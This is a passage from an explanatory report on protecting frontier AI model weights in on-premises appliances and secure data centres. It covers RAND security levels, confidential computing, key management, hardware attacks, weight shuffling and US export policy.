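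Confidential computing enters RAND's scale at SL4. The experts overwhelmingly supported it, although RAND considered the GPU version not yet ready for production in mid-2024. It set three conditions:

1. The trusted execution environment (TEE) protects against physical attacks.
2. A key that the TEE generates, and that exists only inside it, encrypts the weights.
3. The TEE runs only audited, signed code, which outputs nothing except the model's answers.

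The server Google documents for Gemini does not meet the first condition, because the makers of its chips exclude physical attacks from the threats the chips are designed to resist. The second condition conflicts with ordinary key release, in which a separate server holds the key. A provider could meet the third condition with attestation and an outside audit.

Weights could still leave disguised as answers if someone hijacked the software. At SL4, RAND therefore wants hardware, such as a cable with limited bandwidth, to cap all outgoing data. It suggests a yearly cap of perhaps 5% of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that gives:

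0.05 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1,600 bytes per second

This limit is about 400 tokens per second, or 4% of what an appliance producing 10,000 tokens per second would need. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed about whether such limits work at all.

SL4 also prohibits third parties from having any access to the weights or the protected equipment. A customer that hosts the server on its own premises has at least physical access to it, so a strict reading of SL4 rules out on-premises appliances.

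### What developers have aimed for

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both named confidential computing as a goal in May 2024, according to the blogger elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. OpenAI wanted to extend hardware protection from the CPU to AI accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" in its highest security level, which is roughly equivalent to SL5.

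At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs, Google's own AI chips, did not yet support confidential computing. The NVIDIA GPUs in a Gemini appliance did at that time. Both companies' 2024 statements are goals and may not match their present policies. Neither statement shows that a developer has reached SL4 or SL5.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns RAND's top security level into 43 requirements and aims for working protection by 2028 or 2029. Its first revision covers buildings, hardware and staff, which developers must plan years ahead. The SL5 Task Force presented its work at a workshop, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published the agenda in July.

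*Security Architecture*, a document on meeting SL5, calls for accelerators that encrypt traffic between chips, resist tampering where data is in plaintext, and run only authorised code. Google's documented server does not meet the first requirement because its H200 GPUs exchange data unencrypted.

### A data centre built for one job

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a building designed from the start to run a finished model at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A diode can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other, and no return path.

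A data centre that answers prompts still needs a way to send the answers out. One-way links, or data diodes, let its designers put incoming prompts and outgoing answers on separate routes and inspect each. An attacker who sends a malicious prompt then gets no reply along the same link, which makes the system harder to explore. But weights can still leave by the answer route, so the data centre also needs tightly controlled software there.

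RAND wants designers to prove mathematically that the most important components and protocols follow their specifications. Such proofs can rule out classes of programming errors, but they rely on assumptions about the hardware. For example, a proof that assumed reliable memory would not have prevented DDRop, an attack that makes a memory module discard writes.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes similar design choices. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside", and instead removed every unnecessary step and feature. The table combines the two descriptions and compares them with an appliance.

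| | Secure inference data centre | Server in a customer's room |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | One-way links, very limited contact with outside | None, or an ordinary two-way link to the provider |
| Software | Fixed, with few functions | A general serving system that needs updates |
| Hardware | Custom, for one purpose | A standard server with commercial chips |
| Evidence of security | Proofs for critical parts | Attestation, audits and vendors' statements |
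| People on site | As few as possible | The customer's staff, technicians and visitors |
| Objects brought in | Restricted | Whatever the customer allows |
| Availability | Intermittent, with delays | Normally continuous and immediate |

The last row shows a major drawback of the design. A ministry could send documents to such a centre and collect the analysis later, but a factory that needs an answer within a second could not use it. Fixed software also makes it harder to adopt a new model or correct a fault. RAND acknowledges that these limits make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

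In 2024, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". It now says that builders can achieve it with proven technologies. RAND's earlier pessimism was mainly about defending internet-connected systems with off-the-shelf products, and the new design avoids both, so its view has changed less than the two statements suggest. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its optimism is based on the individual technologies, not on experience with a finished centre. The SL5 standard's target of 2028 or 2029 seems a more realistic date for a working site.

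An appliance could adopt some of these measures. For example, it could receive model updates through a data diode, so that no data left the building during an update. But the appliance could not send attestation evidence back to the provider over that link, so the site would still need its own verifier.

### Anthropic and Pattern Labs on confidential inference

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a design closer to an appliance's and names customers' premises as one place to use it. The paper assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE and that the model's owner, the operator and the user don't trust one another.

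The paper recommends making the protected program a general loader that contains no secrets. The program receives both the weights and the model's architecture in encrypted form, so its source code does not reveal how the model works. This weakens a developer's main reason for keeping that code from customers. The paper also says that no party should control the build alone, and suggests reproducible builds as one way for the other parties to check it.

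#### Where to keep the key

The paper compares three places for the key server:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | Convenient, often supports attestation | Someone who takes over the provider's cloud account can change the rules |
| A machine the model's owner controls | Removes the cloud company's power over the key | Needs a secure connection and careful engineering |
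| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected area | Hard to store the key through a restart |

Only the third location meets RAND's second condition. Some TEEs have no safe permanent storage, so the paper suggests a key server that never switches off and keeps the key in encrypted memory. On an isolated appliance, a power cut would then destroy the key, and the provider would have to deliver the model again.

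For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when the model has to load. For an appliance, the provider could have a technician bring the key server for each start and take it away afterwards. The owner would have much less time to attack the server, but every unplanned restart would require a visit.

#### Old images and flaws in the chips

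The paper separates risks in the chips and other purchased components from risks that a system's builders introduce themselves. For example, builders may leave an outdated program with a known flaw on the approved list. An attacker can start that program, which still passes attestation, exploit the flaw and receive the key. The provider must therefore withdraw approval from old software as well as old firmware. The paper also advises against using one key for too many copies of a model, which matters to a provider with hundreds of appliances.

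For flaws in purchased components, the paper mainly recommends prompt patches and, at SL5, experts who search for unknown vulnerabilities. It dates from June 2025, before researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop. Patches do not protect existing processors against those attacks. The paper also leaves out the security of connections between accelerators.

But it describes an alternative that could make those attacks much less useful. In NVIDIA's present design, the weights and their key pass through the CPU's protected memory. In the alternative, only the GPU can obtain the key, and the CPU passes along encrypted weights that it cannot read. An interposer in a main-memory slot would therefore capture only ciphertext.

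For this to work on an appliance, the GPU would also have to check the programs the CPU sends it. Otherwise the owner could submit one that copies the decrypted weights to main memory. *Security Architecture* calls for such a check. Prompts would need the same direct path to the GPU, or the owner could still read them in main memory. The design also wouldn't protect the weights in HBM, which are most likely in plaintext.

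### Could an appliance add enough layers?

#### Fresh memory

Restoring freshness to main memory would block the central step of DDRop. If the processor also mixed its write counters into the encryption, it would remove the repetitions that WireTap and TEE.fail rely on.

Protecting two terabytes in this way would take a lot of memory and time. A chip maker could instead protect a small region for keys, attestation records and the tables that control access to memory, and use ordinary encryption for the rest. This would have lower overhead, because most of the memory holds nothing that helps an attacker forge an attestation report. It would still need new processors, and someone would have to show that the small region contained everything an attacker could use for forgery.

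#### Guards and inspections

A provider could put its own guards around the appliance until better hardware exists. RAND's SL4 rules call for enough guards and electronic security to stop one or two people from reaching the equipment without further approval. Keeping even one guard at a door around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees. That expense is hard to justify for one server but affordable for a site where many customers keep their machines.

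Occasional inspections are cheaper but provide weaker protection. RAND's SL3 rules include a thorough search for unauthorised devices about once a month, so an owner would have weeks between searches to insert an interposer and remove it.

Guards are also of little use against the government of the country they work in. RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, and RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect where intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A tamper-responding rack for eight GPUs would help more than guards because it could destroy the keys before anyone got inside, but no such rack exists.

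#### Splitting the model

If the first half of a model's layers ran in the customer's building and the second half at the provider's site, a thief who took the appliance would get only half the weights. The appliance would send intermediate results to the provider for every token. For a model that represents each token with 8,192 numbers of two bytes, producing 10,000 tokens per second requires:

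8,192 × 2 × 10,000 ≈ 164 million bytes per second

A link of about 1.3 gigabits per second could carry this. Delay is a greater problem, because the model needs each token before it can start the next. If a round trip takes 20 milliseconds, ordinary one-token-at-a-time generation can't exceed 50 tokens per second in each conversation, even without counting the GPUs' computing time.

The provider would also receive data from which it might reconstruct prompts, and the appliance would no longer be air-gapped. Splitting the model therefore removes the main reasons to buy an appliance. The provider could put the second half at another guarded site in the same country, but a government that controls both sites can seize both halves.

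#### Shuffling the weights

CloakLM, the defence by Jain and colleagues, is far easier to install, since it adds only about 300 lines to existing serving software. It makes stolen memory harder to interpret in three ways:

1. It fills the link between CPU and GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data over it.
2. It loads the model's layers in random order.
3. It scatters the weights over random two-megabyte pages of GPU memory and can rearrange them while the model runs.

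The researchers tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs with open models of 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they reconstructed 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours, but with it they failed to reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. CloakLM did not slow answers as long as it reshuffled only about once every thousand steps, but it added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to loading time.

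They had no device to tap the CPU–GPU link, so they also emulated an attack on it in software. Shuffling the layers alone cut the accuracy of a small stolen classifier from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

The memory-dump test is less reassuring than it looks. The attackers tried different orders of the pages, looking for one that gave a correct answer. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, so this was bound to fail. A better attacker would look for pages that belong together. A terabyte has about 500,000 pages, or about 125 billion pairs, which computers can check if there is a quick test for neighbouring pages. Jain and colleagues didn't try this, though they accept that attackers may adapt.

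CloakLM also assumes a trusted host, including its hypervisor and drivers. An appliance's owner may control the hypervisor, so the shuffling software would have to run inside the confidential virtual machine. But the GPU still needs a table of where each page is, and GPUs usually keep such tables in their own memory. A complete dump of that memory would then include the table needed to put the pages back in order. CloakLM could delay a thief who has only a partial dump, but the provider should not count it as an independent layer of protection against a state laboratory.

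### Should the most capable models stay in guarded sites?

The commercial case for appliances is that a thief may gain little from an ageing model. If a model loses half its market value every six months, weights stolen eighteen months after release are worth an eighth of their original value. The provider can also choose its customers, offer smaller models and keep its newest model off the appliances. RAND's framework allows this, because it ties the level of security to the risk a model poses and doesn't require SL5 for every model.

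An appliance also contains less than a developer's own data centre. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier training sites are in special danger partly because they hold weights, algorithms and training data in one place. A thief who opens an appliance gets the weights, and perhaps the architecture, but not the methods and data needed to train the next model.

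The Federal News Network commentary *The missing component of government AI deployment* (2026) argues that US agencies don't have to choose between capable AI and security. The argument relies on hardware isolation, attestation and systems that work without outside connections. It is most convincing for agencies that already do secret work in heavily guarded buildings, because those buildings, unlike a hospital's server room, provide much of the physical protection the chips lack.

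People who favour keeping the best models in guarded sites point out that theft is permanent and that a model may not become less dangerous as its price falls. A model that can help someone design a biological weapon remains dangerous after a better one replaces it, unless defences improve. Attackers are also improving. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly help less well-funded attackers, and proposes a national effort to reach SL5. An appliance installed today would still have its original chips when it faced those attackers.

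IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns of sabotage as well as theft. Sabotage is often missing from the commercial argument, but an attacker who alters a bank's or ministry's model might do more harm than one who copies it, even if the model is old.

The two sides disagree mainly about how dangerous the models are and how quickly others catch up. The evidence on hardware favours caution, because present chips fail RAND's first condition for SL4. A developer that believes a state would make stealing a model a top priority should therefore not put that model in a room the customer controls. An older or smaller model is a more reasonable risk, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fits that description better than the full Gemini that Driggers promised.

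A guarded site inside the customer's country could be a compromise. It would keep data under local law and let several customers share the cost of protection. But it would not satisfy a customer that refuses to let data leave its own building, and it would not protect the weights from the local government.

#### What US rules say about weights abroad

US policy has recently encouraged such exports. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Executive Order 14320, issued later that year, set up a programme to promote packages of American AI technology abroad. Each package must include hardware, models and measures to secure them.

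According to elsiejang1, the programme does not specify what that security should look like at the hardware level. NIST's guidance on confidential computing does not specify this either, because NIST last updated it in February 2023, five months before NVIDIA shipped its first confidential GPUs. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) examines threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations, but it is a July draft for comment, so it does not bind a company that sends an appliance overseas.
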